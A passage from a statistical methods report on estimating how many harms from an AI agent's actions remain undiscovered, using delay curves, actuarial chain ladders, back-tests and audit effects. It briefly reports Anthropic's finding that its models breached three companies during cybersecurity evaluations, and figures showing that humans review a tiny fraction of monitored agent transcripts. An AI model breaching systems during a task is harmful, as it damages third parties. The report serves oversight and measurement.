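Later results exist for three of the dates. The two-year figure is in Cope and colleagues' own paper. The three-year figure is in Laetsch, Maude and colleagues' *Three-Year Update of Tisagenlecleucel in Pediatric and Young Adult Patients* (2023), and *Long-Term Clinical Outcomes of Tisagenlecleucel in Pediatric and Young Adult Patients* (2026) gives two five-year figures. The 95 percent intervals for the five-year figures come from CancerNetwork's *Tisagenlecleucel Shows Durable Efficacy in Pediatric/Young Adult ALL*.

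| Years after treatment | Projected survival, trial data plus experts | Observed survival |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67.5% (49.5–83.1) | 66% (54–76) |
| 3 | 61.1% (39.5–81.3) | 63% (51–73) |
| 5 | 54.9% (24.5–80.5) | 62.4% (50.2–72.4) |
| 5, with follow-up ending at any later transplant | 54.9% (24.5–80.5) | 55.0% (41.4–66.7) |

The projection almost exactly matches the five-year result only if follow-up ends when a patient receives a stem cell transplant, which 18 of the 79 patients did after the treatment. If the analysis keeps following those patients, the projection is 7.5 points too low. Both results are well inside the projected interval, but that interval is 56 points wide, so few outcomes could have fallen outside it. The central projection was good in this one trial, but this is weak evidence that expert opinion generally improves a projection, particularly as the Gompertz curve gave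 similar central values without it.

The experts also disagreed. Six of the seven underestimated survival at two years, while the most optimistic, who expected survival to stay almost constant, was almost exactly right. Cope and colleagues suggest running the most extreme experts' estimates as separate low and high scenarios, which would have kept the optimistic estimate in the analysis.

### Using outside information to narrow the range

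A new agent's log can't determine the tail, so an operator who wants a narrower range of projected rates has to use outside data. The main objection is that harms in that data may have been discovered through a different process, and this problem takes a different form for each source.

Delay records for similar harms are the most direct source of evidence about the tail. Suppose people followed a previous agent for a full year and found 300 harms, 63 percent of them within 90 days. Dividing the new agent's 559 harms by 0.63 projects 887 by one year, without any assumption about the shape of the curve. Insurers use ratios of this kind to project unpaid claims. If the 300 harms are independent, sampling error in the 63 percent gives a range of about 820 to 970. But the previous agent's record ends at one year, so it doesn't help project the eventual total.

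The ratio also gives a wrong projection if discovery has become faster. In a constructed case where better monitoring shortens λ from 120 to 40 days, people find 829 of 1,000 eventual harms within 90 days. Dividing 829 by the old ratio of 63 percent projects about 1,320 harms by one year, a third more than the true 991. Comparing the two agents' first 90 days would help reveal the problem, because more of the new agent's discoveries would come after short delays. It wouldn't reveal a change that affected only late discoveries, such as the end of a yearly audit.

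A less rigid way to use earlier records is an *informative prior*, a distribution that describes how plausible each parameter value was before the new data arrived. Fixing k at 0.7 narrowed the constructed agent's day-90 interval from 760–2,200 eventual harms to roughly 830–1,370. A prior centred on 0.7 that allows values from 0.6 to 0.8 would give an interval between those two in width, and would better reflect the uncertainty about how well one agent's record applies to another.

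A Bayesian analysis multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so the prior determines the result where the likelihood is flat. The lognormals with 2,000 and 5,000 harms have almost equal likelihoods on the four early counts. If 2,000 is three times as probable as 5,000 under the prior, it will still be about three times as probable after the analysis. Repeating the analysis with a second defensible prior shows how much of the apparent precision comes from the data.

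People who handle complaints or audit the agent's work can also judge how late harms tend to surface. The most useful question for them is what share of all the harms that people will ever discover will still be hidden after one year. The four constructed curves imply very different answers:

| Constructed curve | Share still hidden at one year |
|---|---|
| Weibull, 1,000 eventual harms | 11% |
| Weibull, 2,000 eventual harms | 45% |
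| Lognormal, 2,000 eventual harms | 53% |
| Lognormal, 5,000 eventual harms | 79% |

If the operator projects that 900 harms will be known by one year and the experts think that 10 to 40 percent of all harms will still be hidden then, the eventual total is between 900/0.9 and 900/0.6, or 1,000 to 1,500.

Experts may extend the curve they have just seen. Cope and colleagues worried that the flat end of the ELIANA survival curve had influenced their experts too much, and they cite a study in which only 11 percent of clinicians understood such curves and could interpret the confidence intervals. It is safer to show experts the counts and ask for their estimates before showing any fitted model. When experts judge a new kind of agent, their experience also comes mainly from human errors, which people may find sooner because the person who made a mistake sometimes remembers it and comes back to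 fix it.

*SurvInt* (Gallacher, 2024) offers a tool that finds a standard curve that passes exactly through points the user supplies from outside data or expert opinion. Suppose experts think that people discover 50 percent of harms within 90 days and 80 percent within a year. Only one Weibull curve passes through both points, with k = 0.60 and λ = 166 days. If 559 harms are found by day 90, this curve implies a total of about 1,120. But it also implies 189 harms by day 10, when the constructed agent had 161, a gap more than twice the random variation. An analyst should therefore compare such a curve with the early counts before using it.

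*Model averaging* keeps several models and gives each a weight proportional to e^(−Δ/2), where Δ is the model's AIC minus the lowest AIC. A model 2 points worse than the best gets a weight 2.7 times smaller, and one 8 points worse gets a weight 55 times smaller. Analysts don't have to pick one family and discard the rest, and an interval from the average can include the disagreement between models.

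The weights come entirely from the fit to the observed period, though, so they provide little information about the tail. In the constructed example, averaging the Weibull with the 2,000-harm lognormal gives weights of 53 and 47 percent and an eventual total of about 1,470. Using the 5,000-harm lognormal instead barely changes the weights but raises the eventual total to about 2,900. The average at one year rises only from about 915 to 960. Averaging is reasonable for a nearby horizon, but the average for the eventual rate depends mostly on which models the analyst includes.

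An operator can also limit the tail by stating a maximum delay. Under the lognormal with 2,000 eventual harms, 100 surface more than a century after the action, and under the one with 5,000, about 1,500 do. Few customers, records or companies last that long. If the operator has good reason to believe nobody will discover harms after ten years, the two totals fall to 1,570 and 2,199, the numbers discovered by then under each curve.

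The reason for a cap on the delay has to apply to the specific harm. A filing deadline for invoice disputes doesn't limit the delay for a privacy breach caused by the same email, and deleting the logs doesn't stop people from discovering harms. Even a well-justified ten-year cap leaves a wide range of projected rates in this example, and a shorter cap needs stronger justification because it removes more of the projected harms.

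### Building a sensitivity table

A sensitivity table shows how far the projection moves when the analyst changes one assumption at a time. It takes six steps:

1. Choose the horizons before fitting any curve. Twice the longest age in the data, one year and "eventually" are a reasonable set. If people discover some kinds of harm much faster than others, make a separate table for each kind.

2. Fit a cure model with each family of delay curves, and keep every curve whose profile log-likelihood is within 1.9 of that family's best. If harms share root causes, first divide the log-likelihood differences by the average number of harms per cause. This is a rough correction, but without it the range will be much too narrow.

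3. Add a row for each piece of outside information. Record its source and any known difference in how people discovered the harms, such as a new monitor or another type of customer.

4. Add a row for any cap on the delay, with the reason for it.

5. Change the late part of the curve directly. *Treatment of Follicular Lymphoma With CHOP and Anti-CD20 Therapy*, which estimated a cure rate from 15 years of follow-up, did this even after choosing a lognormal cure model by AIC. Its sensitivity analyses used several maximum follow-up times and inflated the later rates. For the constructed Weibull, doubling the hazard after day 90 raises the one-year count from 887 to 971, and halving it lowers the count to 776. The eventual total stays at 1,000 in both cases because the hazard affects only the timing. To test the eventual rate, the analyst also has to change the number of harms still hidden.

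6. Keep implausible rows in the table and write down who considered them implausible and why. Otherwise a reader can't tell a tail that the analyst rejected from one that nobody tried.

For the constructed agent at day 90, with all 559 harms treated as independent, part of the table might look like this:

| Assumption | Harms by one year | Eventual harms |
|---|---|---|
| No further discoveries (the minimum) | 559 | 559 |
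| Weibull, best fit | 887 | 1,000 |
| Weibull, all curves compatible with the data | 750–1,100 | 760–2,200 |
| Lognormal with 2,000 harms | 947 | 2,000 |
| Lognormal with 5,000 harms | 1,040 | 5,000 |
| The same lognormal, with a ten-year cap | 1,040 | 2,199 |
| Weibull, hazard halved or doubled after day 90 | 776–971 | 1,000 |
| Share found by day 90 from the previous agent | 820–970 | No estimate |
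| Experts: 10–40% still hidden at one year | 900 (assumed) | 1,000–1,500 |

Suppose the operator will withdraw the agent if more than 1.5 percent of its actions (1,500 of the 100,000) prove harmful. If the limit applies to the first year, every row leads to the same decision, so the operator can act without choosing a tail. If it applies to the eventual rate, the operator would keep the agent in service under the best-fitting Weibull but withdraw it under both lognormals, even with the ten-year cap. The operator would then need longer follow-up, or a reason beyond the first 90 days of data to prefer one tail.

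## Checking a projection against later data and reporting it

The sensitivity table shows how much a projection depends on its assumptions, but not whether the method predicts well. An operator can test the method by waiting for new discoveries, or sooner by using discoveries already on record. In a *back-test*, the analyst repeats the projection using only the data available at an earlier date and compares the result with what people later discovered, as the myeloma researchers did with their data cuts.

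### Running a back-test

1. Choose an earlier cut-off. Remove the actions executed after it, hide every later discovery, and recalculate the ages of the remaining actions.

2. Refit p and the delay curve from scratch, following the same rules as for the current projection.

3. Predict how many harms people will discover from those actions between the earlier cut-off and the real one. The interval has to cover both the uncertainty in the curve and the random variation in the count.

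4. Compare the prediction with the hidden count.

The analyst should start from the copy of the harm register saved at the earlier date, because today's register contains information that nobody had then.

In the running constructed example, an analyst at day 90 could hide everything after day 30. That leaves 315 known harms and 244 hidden ones. Two cure models fitted to the first 30 days give these predictions for the next 60, if the harms are independent:

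| Model fitted at day 30 | Predicted new harms | 95% interval | Harms actually found | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 244 | 130–370 | 244 | 240 |
| Exponential | 86 | 50–145 | 244 | 4,055 |

The Weibull model's central prediction matches the true count exactly only because the constructed delays follow a Weibull distribution. The exponential model estimates a mean delay of 20 days from the first month, so it predicts that discovery will be nearly complete by day 90. Its interval is less than half as wide as the Weibull model's, and the true count is far outside it.

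The interval score in the last column combines precision and accuracy, and lower is better. For a 95 percent interval, the score is the interval's width plus 40 (2 divided by 0.05) times the distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval. The exponential model's score is 95 + 40 × 99 = 4,055. Johnson and colleagues score their disease nowcasts with a weighted average of such scores over several intervals.

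One back-test can't show whether 95 percent intervals contain 95 percent of outcomes. If the true coverage were only 80 percent, the outcomes of five independent back-tests would still all fall inside their intervals about a third of the time. Johnson and colleagues checked months of daily nowcasts of German COVID-19 hospitalisations. Their 50 percent intervals contained 55 percent of the outcomes and their 95 percent intervals 96 percent, so the intervals were slightly too wide. They set the widths directly from the errors of 60 earlier nowcasts, which a new agent's operator cannot do. Repeating the back-test at ten cut-offs within the same 90 days doesn't give ten independent tests, because most of them include the same harms.

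Johnson and colleagues also compared each nowcast with the data available exactly 40 days later. Without a fixed lag, older predictions would look worse than newer ones simply because more late reports had arrived.

An analyst who tries many models and keeps one that passes the check against hidden data has used that data to choose the model. *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany* avoided this by preregistering its comparison of eight methods. The research teams behind the methods submitted their predictions to a public repository every day during the epidemic. An operator can do something similar by publishing a prediction for the next update.

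A back-test is also weak evidence about distant horizons. The age of the actions triples between day 30 and day 90, so a successful back-test over that period is some evidence for a projection from day 90 to about day 270. To test a one-year projection over the same multiple of age, the analyst would have to hide everything after day 22. Even then, curves that agree up to day 90 can diverge by one year, as the four constructed curves did, and no back-test on a 90-day record can test the eventual rate.

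### The chain-ladder method

Insurers must set money aside for accidents that have happened but that nobody has reported yet. Their usual method, the *chain ladder*, applies the growth seen in older cohorts to younger ones. Suppose the constructed agent executes two more cohorts of 100,000 actions, on days 30 and 60. On day 90 the operator has the six counts in ordinary type, and the method fills in the three in italics:

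| Cohort executed on | Harms by age 30 days | By age 60 days | By age 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 315 | 460 | 559 |
| Day 30 | 315 | 460 | *559* |
| Day 60 | 315 | *460* | *559* |

The two cohorts with at least 60 days of follow-up give a growth factor from day 30 to day 60 of (460 + 460)/(315 + 315) = 1.46. The factor from day 60 to day 90 is 559/460, or 1.22. Their product, 559/315 or 1.77, is the factor from day 30 to day 90. The youngest cohort's 315 harms are therefore projected to reach 559 by day 90.

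The ratio 1.77 is F(90)/F(30), where F is the delay distribution. The chain ladder estimates this ratio without assuming a Weibull or any other distribution family, so it is a useful check on a fitted curve at ages that some cohort has already reached.

Mack (1993), in *Distribution-free Calculation of the Standard Error of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates*, worked out how uncertain such a projection is. He assumed that every cohort has the same expected growth factor at a given age, that cohorts are independent of one another, and that the variance of a cohort's next count is proportional to its current count. Write f for the growth factor at each step and σ² for the constant of proportionality, which the analyst estimates from how much the cohorts' individual factors scatter around f. Then

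**(standard error)² = (projected count)² × Σ (σ²/f²) × (1/A + 1/B)**

where the sum runs over the steps still to come. A is the cohort's own count at the start of the step, and B is the combined count, at the same age, of the older cohorts that supplied f. The 1/A term covers chance in the cohort's own future, and the 1/B term covers error in the estimated factor.

If the constructed harms are independent, σ² is roughly f − 1, or 0.46 for the first step and 0.22 for the second, and the youngest cohort's 559 has a standard error of about 23. If harms come in groups of 14 with a shared cause, σ² is 14 times as large and the standard error is about 85. With enough cohorts, the scatter between them shows such clustering even if nobody has identified the causes. Here the second factor comes from a single cohort, so there is no scatter to measure, and Mack's method would have to extrapolate σ²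 from earlier steps.

Projections are most uncertain for young cohorts with most of their growth ahead. In one of Mack's examples, on mortgage guarantee insurance, claims grew elevenfold between the first and second year. The standard error for the youngest year's outstanding claims was 133 percent of the estimate.

*Unbiased estimator for the ultimate claim prediction error in the chain-ladder model* finds that Mack's formula can, with non-negligible probability, materially misestimate the true uncertainty. Mack also warned that his standard error leaves out the possibility that the model is wrong or that the future differs from the past. His extreme example of such a change, in *Measuring the Variability of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates* (1997), is the emergence of asbestos claims.

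### Growth beyond the oldest cohort

The chain ladder can project only to the age of the oldest cohort. To project further, insurers multiply by a *tail factor*, which accounts for all later growth. No cohort has been observed that long, so the factor rests on an assumption, as the tail of a fitted curve does.

Herman, Shapland and colleagues (2013), in *The Estimation of Loss Development Tail Factors*, surveyed the methods in use among actuaries. The simplest, which Martin Bondy suggested in the 1960s, repeats the last observed growth factor, and a variant squares it. In *The Standard Error of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates* (1999), Mack suggests another, which extends the logarithms of f − 1 along a straight line and multiplies the resulting factors together. For the constructed example at day 90, the three rules give:

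| Rule | Tail factor | Eventual harms per cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Mack's straight line | 1.20 | 671 |
| Repeat the last factor | 1.22 | 679 |
| Square the last factor | 1.48 | 826 |
| True factor in the example | 1.79 | 1,000 |

All three are too low, and Herman and colleagues warn that repeating the last factor may seriously understate a long tail. The lognormal with 5,000 eventual harms, which fits the same counts, would need a factor of 8.9. An error in the tail factor also affects every cohort, because the same factor multiplies them all.

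*Improved Estimation of Parametric Tail Factor Models* (Shoun, 2025) attributes the difficulty of estimating tail factors to sparse and volatile data. Mack acknowledges that the final factor is the actuary's personal assessment. In his example, the actuary expects a factor of 1.05 and also has to supply its likely error (0.02) and the random variation around it (0.03 for a cohort of average size). Adding a tail factor without its own error would make the projection look more certain than it is.

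### How an audit breaks both methods

Fitted delay curves and chain-ladder factors both assume that people will go on discovering harms as they did before. Suppose instead that the operator audits all past actions on day 60. In the original constructed cohort, people have found 460 harms by then and 540 are hidden. The audit finds half of the hidden ones, 270, and ordinary discovery continues at its usual rate among the rest:

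| | Without the audit | With the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Found by day 60 | 460 | 730 |
| Found in the next 30 days | 99 | 49 |
| Found by day 90 | 559 | 779 |
| Still hidden at day 90 | 441 | 221 |
| Found by one year | 887 | 943 |

An analyst with only the counts on the right would see that discovery has slowed sharply and that the curve seems to be levelling off near 800. The pace has halved because the register already held half of the harms that people would have found in those 30 days. The eventual total is still 1,000, as long as the audit finds only harms that would have been found anyway. If it also finds harms that nobody would otherwise have found, p goes up.

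A back-test would fail too. The correct curve, fitted before the audit, predicts 99 new harms by day 90, but people find 319, including the 270 from the audit. The analyst might then discard a good curve because nobody recorded the change in how harms were found.

The audit affects the chain ladder differently because it reaches each cohort at a different age. The cohort executed on day 30 is 30 days old at the audit, which raises its count at that age from 315 to 658. The cohort executed on day 60, just after the audit, gets no such increase. The pooled factors become 1.50 and 1.07, which give a projection of 505 harms by age 90 for the youngest cohort. The true figure is 559 if there is no other audit. Someone who also took the factor of 1.07 as a sign that growth had nearly ended would estimate an eventual total just over half the true 1,000.

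Mack gives two checks for problems of this kind. The first is to look for cohorts in which unusually high growth in one period tends to be followed by unusually low growth in the next. Faster discovery produces that pattern because it moves harms from later periods to earlier ones. The second is to mark each growth factor as above or below the median for its age, then compare all the factors from one calendar period. If nearly all are on the same side, something in that period probably affected them. Mack's threshold is a 10 percent probability of a split that uneven occurring by chance, so a period needs at least five usable factors. An operator would need about two months of weekly cohorts to get that many, and keeping a dated list of audits and new tools is quicker.

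Anthropic's audit of its own tests had an effect like this. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, the company began reviewing transcripts on 23 July 2026 and had identified all three incidents by 24 July. The earliest dated from April, so a chart of discoveries would have stayed at zero for about three months and then jumped to three within two days. Neither a delay curve nor a growth factor could have predicted the jump, because the review began in response to OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

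### Modelling discovery by date as well as age

Crevecoeur, Antonio and Verbelen (2018), in *Modeling the number of hidden events subject to observation delay*, deal with changing discovery by giving every calendar date its own length. People report fewer insurance claims at weekends, for example, so a Sunday counts as a short day. They call this length the *observation exposure* and let it depend on features of the date and of the event. In the simplest version of their model,

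**share of harms still hidden = exp(−total exposure since execution)**

For the constructed Weibull, the total exposure by age t is (t/120)^0.7, which is 0.616 by day 60 and 0.818 by day 90. An audit that finds half of the hidden harms halves the hidden share, so it adds ln 2, or 0.693, on the day it happens. That single day therefore has more exposure than the first 60 days together. By day 90 the first cohort's total is

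**0.616 + 0.693 + 0.202 = 1.511**

and exp(−1.511) is 0.221, so people have found 77.9 percent of the harms. Dividing 779 by 0.779 gives back the correct total of 1,000. The same calculation works for the second cohort. The third has no exposure from the audit, and its visible share stays at 31.5 percent.

The pace of discovery after the audit helps to estimate what share of the hidden harms the audit found. If the curve fitted before the audit predicts 99 harms in the next 30 days and people find only 49, the audit presumably removed about half of the hidden harms. Since it found 270, there were about 540 hidden harms before it. If the harms are independent, the uncertainty in the predicted and observed counts leaves a range of very roughly 850 to 1,500 eventual harms. That is narrower than the range from 90 days of ordinary follow-up (760 to 2,200), and it doesn't depend on a tail beyond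 day 90.

This estimate assumes that the audit is as likely to find harms that would have surfaced in five years as harms that would have surfaced next week. If it mostly finds the easy ones, discovery slows more than it should, and the estimate of hidden harms is too low. An operator can test this assumption by planting known faults of both kinds in the records before the audit.

Short records are rarely enough to estimate a separate effect for every calendar date. The calendar date is always the execution date plus the age, so a gradual improvement in discovery can look almost exactly like a gradual change in the harm rate combined with a different delay curve. Effects of events with known dates, such as an audit or the installation of a monitor, are much safer to include.

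The discovery of harms can also change quickly without any announcement. *A Powerful Modelling Framework for Nowcasting and Forecasting COVID-19 and Other Diseases* found that in several regions of England the share of deaths reported within two days changed substantially between 8 and 22 April 2020. Using only recent data may not capture a change this fast. Günther, Bender and colleagues (2020), in *Nowcasting the COVID‐19 pandemic in Bavaria*, instead built a model whose reporting delays could change over time. But they had many reports every day, and an operator with a few hundred harms can estimate only a few such changes.

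### Monitors, backlogs and new versions

A new monitor adds exposure every day once it is installed. In the constructed example, if it doubles the daily exposure from day 60, people find about 180 harms in the next 30 days instead of 99. The agent seems to have become more dangerous, although its eventual harm rate has not changed.

A review backlog delays the confirmation of harms. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50 of them. If the constructed operator could confirm only 50 harms a week, it would count 71 by day 10, 214 by day 30 and 429 by day 60. The reviewers' capacity, rather than the timing of the harms, would determine this steady rise. The backlog would clear around day 69, and the day 90 count would be 559, the same as without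 a backlog. The factor from day 30 to day 90 would therefore be 2.61 instead of 1.77. If the operator then hired enough reviewers to avoid a backlog and applied the 2.61 factor to the next cohort, it would project 823 harms by day 90 instead of 559.

A new version of the agent can change the harm rate, the kinds of harm and the speed of discovery at once. Growth factors from the old version are then misleading in the same way as the ratio borrowed from a previous agent whose harms were discovered more slowly.

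The same thing happens with real data when analysts borrow delays from the wrong group. Johnson and colleagues applied the national delay pattern to each age group, and the error score more than doubled for children under five, whose cases arrived sooner than average. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts more broadly that traditional actuarial modelling will struggle with AI because the technology changes so fast. Grouping actions into a separate cohort for each agent version at least makes the problem visible, but leaves fewer harms in each cohort.

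### What to report

An operator's published estimate should contain:

- the number of actions and harms at each age, with serious harms listed separately
- the cut-off
- what counts as discovery, and how many cases are still open
- the observed rate
- a projected rate by a stated horizon, with its interval
- the eventual rate, as a range across models
- the result of the latest back-test, including failures
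- any audit, new monitor, backlog or new version, with its date and the actions it affected
- the date of the next update, and a prediction for it.

The counts by age matter most because, unlike a single percentage, they let other analysts repeat the projection with a different tail.

For the running example, assume that the agent executed all 100,000 actions on 1 April 2026. A specimen statement, with every detail constructed, could read:

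> The agent executed 100,000 actions on 1 April 2026. By the cut-off at the end of 30 June (UTC), staff had confirmed that 559 of them, or 0.56 percent, caused harm. The count was 161 at 10 days, 315 at 30 days and 460 at 60 days. None of the harms was serious. Fourteen cases are still open. A harm counts as discovered on the day staff confirm it. We did not change the monitoring or the agent during this period. We project that 0.75 to 1.1 percent of the actions will have proved harmful within a year of execution. The eventual rate is at least 0.56 percent. Estimates from models that fit the data about equally well range from 0.76 to 5 percent, and the data do not rule out a higher figure. We calculated these ranges as if harms were independent, so they are too narrow if many harms share a cause. They exclude harm that nobody ever discovers. Using only discoveries from the first 30 days,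 our Weibull model predicted 130 to 370 more harms by day 90, and staff confirmed 244. We expect staff to confirm another 50 to 100 by 30 July, the cut-off for our next update, and will say so if the count falls outside that range.

The prediction for 30 July covers only another 30 days, so all four curves compared earlier give a count within its range. A count outside that range would more likely reflect a change in discovery or clustered harms than show which curve has the right tail.

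### What developers currently disclose

Anthropic's review of its tests gave the total number of runs examined, which most accounts of incidents lack. The company examined 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six affected runs, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*. That is about 4 per 100,000. To project an eventual rate, an analyst would also need the dates of the runs and an estimate of how many breaches such a review misses. Anthropic says it will update its post if any details change. A fixed date for the next update would tell readers more, because without one they can't tell whether the company has found nothing new or stopped looking.

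Other published figures cover how much of the agents' activity people review. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people at Anthropic look at about 0.0001 percent of it or less. From OpenAI's figures, they calculate that 0.001 to 0.01 percent of its internal coding sessions were escalated for review. These shares help show how many harms could go unnoticed, but not how long anyone has followed the actions. Pistillo and colleagues describe disclosure about companies' internal use of agents as voluntary, sporadic and based on each company's own metrics, and propose a common minimum standard for it. Counts of harm by age of action would fit well in such a standard.

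Insurers don't have the missing records either. Li writes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that thin audit trails and unpredictable behaviour make agents' liability hard to price.

### When to report only a lower bound

Sometimes the data can't support an upper limit on the eventual rate, and the operator should report only that it is at least the rate observed so far. This happens when the profile likelihood stays nearly flat up to p = 100 percent, when every model fails its back-test, when the way harms are discovered has changed so recently that nobody has seen the new pattern, or when there are only a few dozen harms from a handful of causes.

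The constructed agent is in this position on day 10, when it has 161 harms and the interval runs up to all 100,000 actions. The operator can say that at least 0.16 percent of these actions were harmful. The lower bound on the underlying rate, which also applies to future actions, is about 0.14 percent because it allows for random variation.

A lower bound on the eventual harm rate can justify refusing to expand deployment, but not approving the expansion. If the operator's limit is 0.1 percent, the day-10 count already exceeds it, so the operator can refuse without modeling the tail. The same count is almost no help in judging whether the agent will stay below a limit of 1.5 percent.

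The operator may still want to expand before it has an upper limit. One way is to cap the number of actions so that even the worst plausible rate would be tolerable:

**largest number of actions = tolerable number of harms ÷ highest rate not ruled out**

Suppose the operator could accept 10,000 minor billing errors. On day 90, the operator could allow a million actions under the best-fitting Weibull, but only 200,000 under the lognormal with a 5 percent eventual rate. On day 10, when the data can't rule out even a 100 percent rate, the cap would be 10,000 actions, a tenth of what the agent has already done. If the harms could be serious, the tolerable number may be close to zero, and the operator would need another reason to expand, such as a way to reverse every action before it can do damage.

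Expansion also adds many young actions, which pull the crude rate down as growth in use does. The operator should therefore judge each stage by its harms at fixed ages and start the next stage only after the new cohort reaches, say, 90 days.
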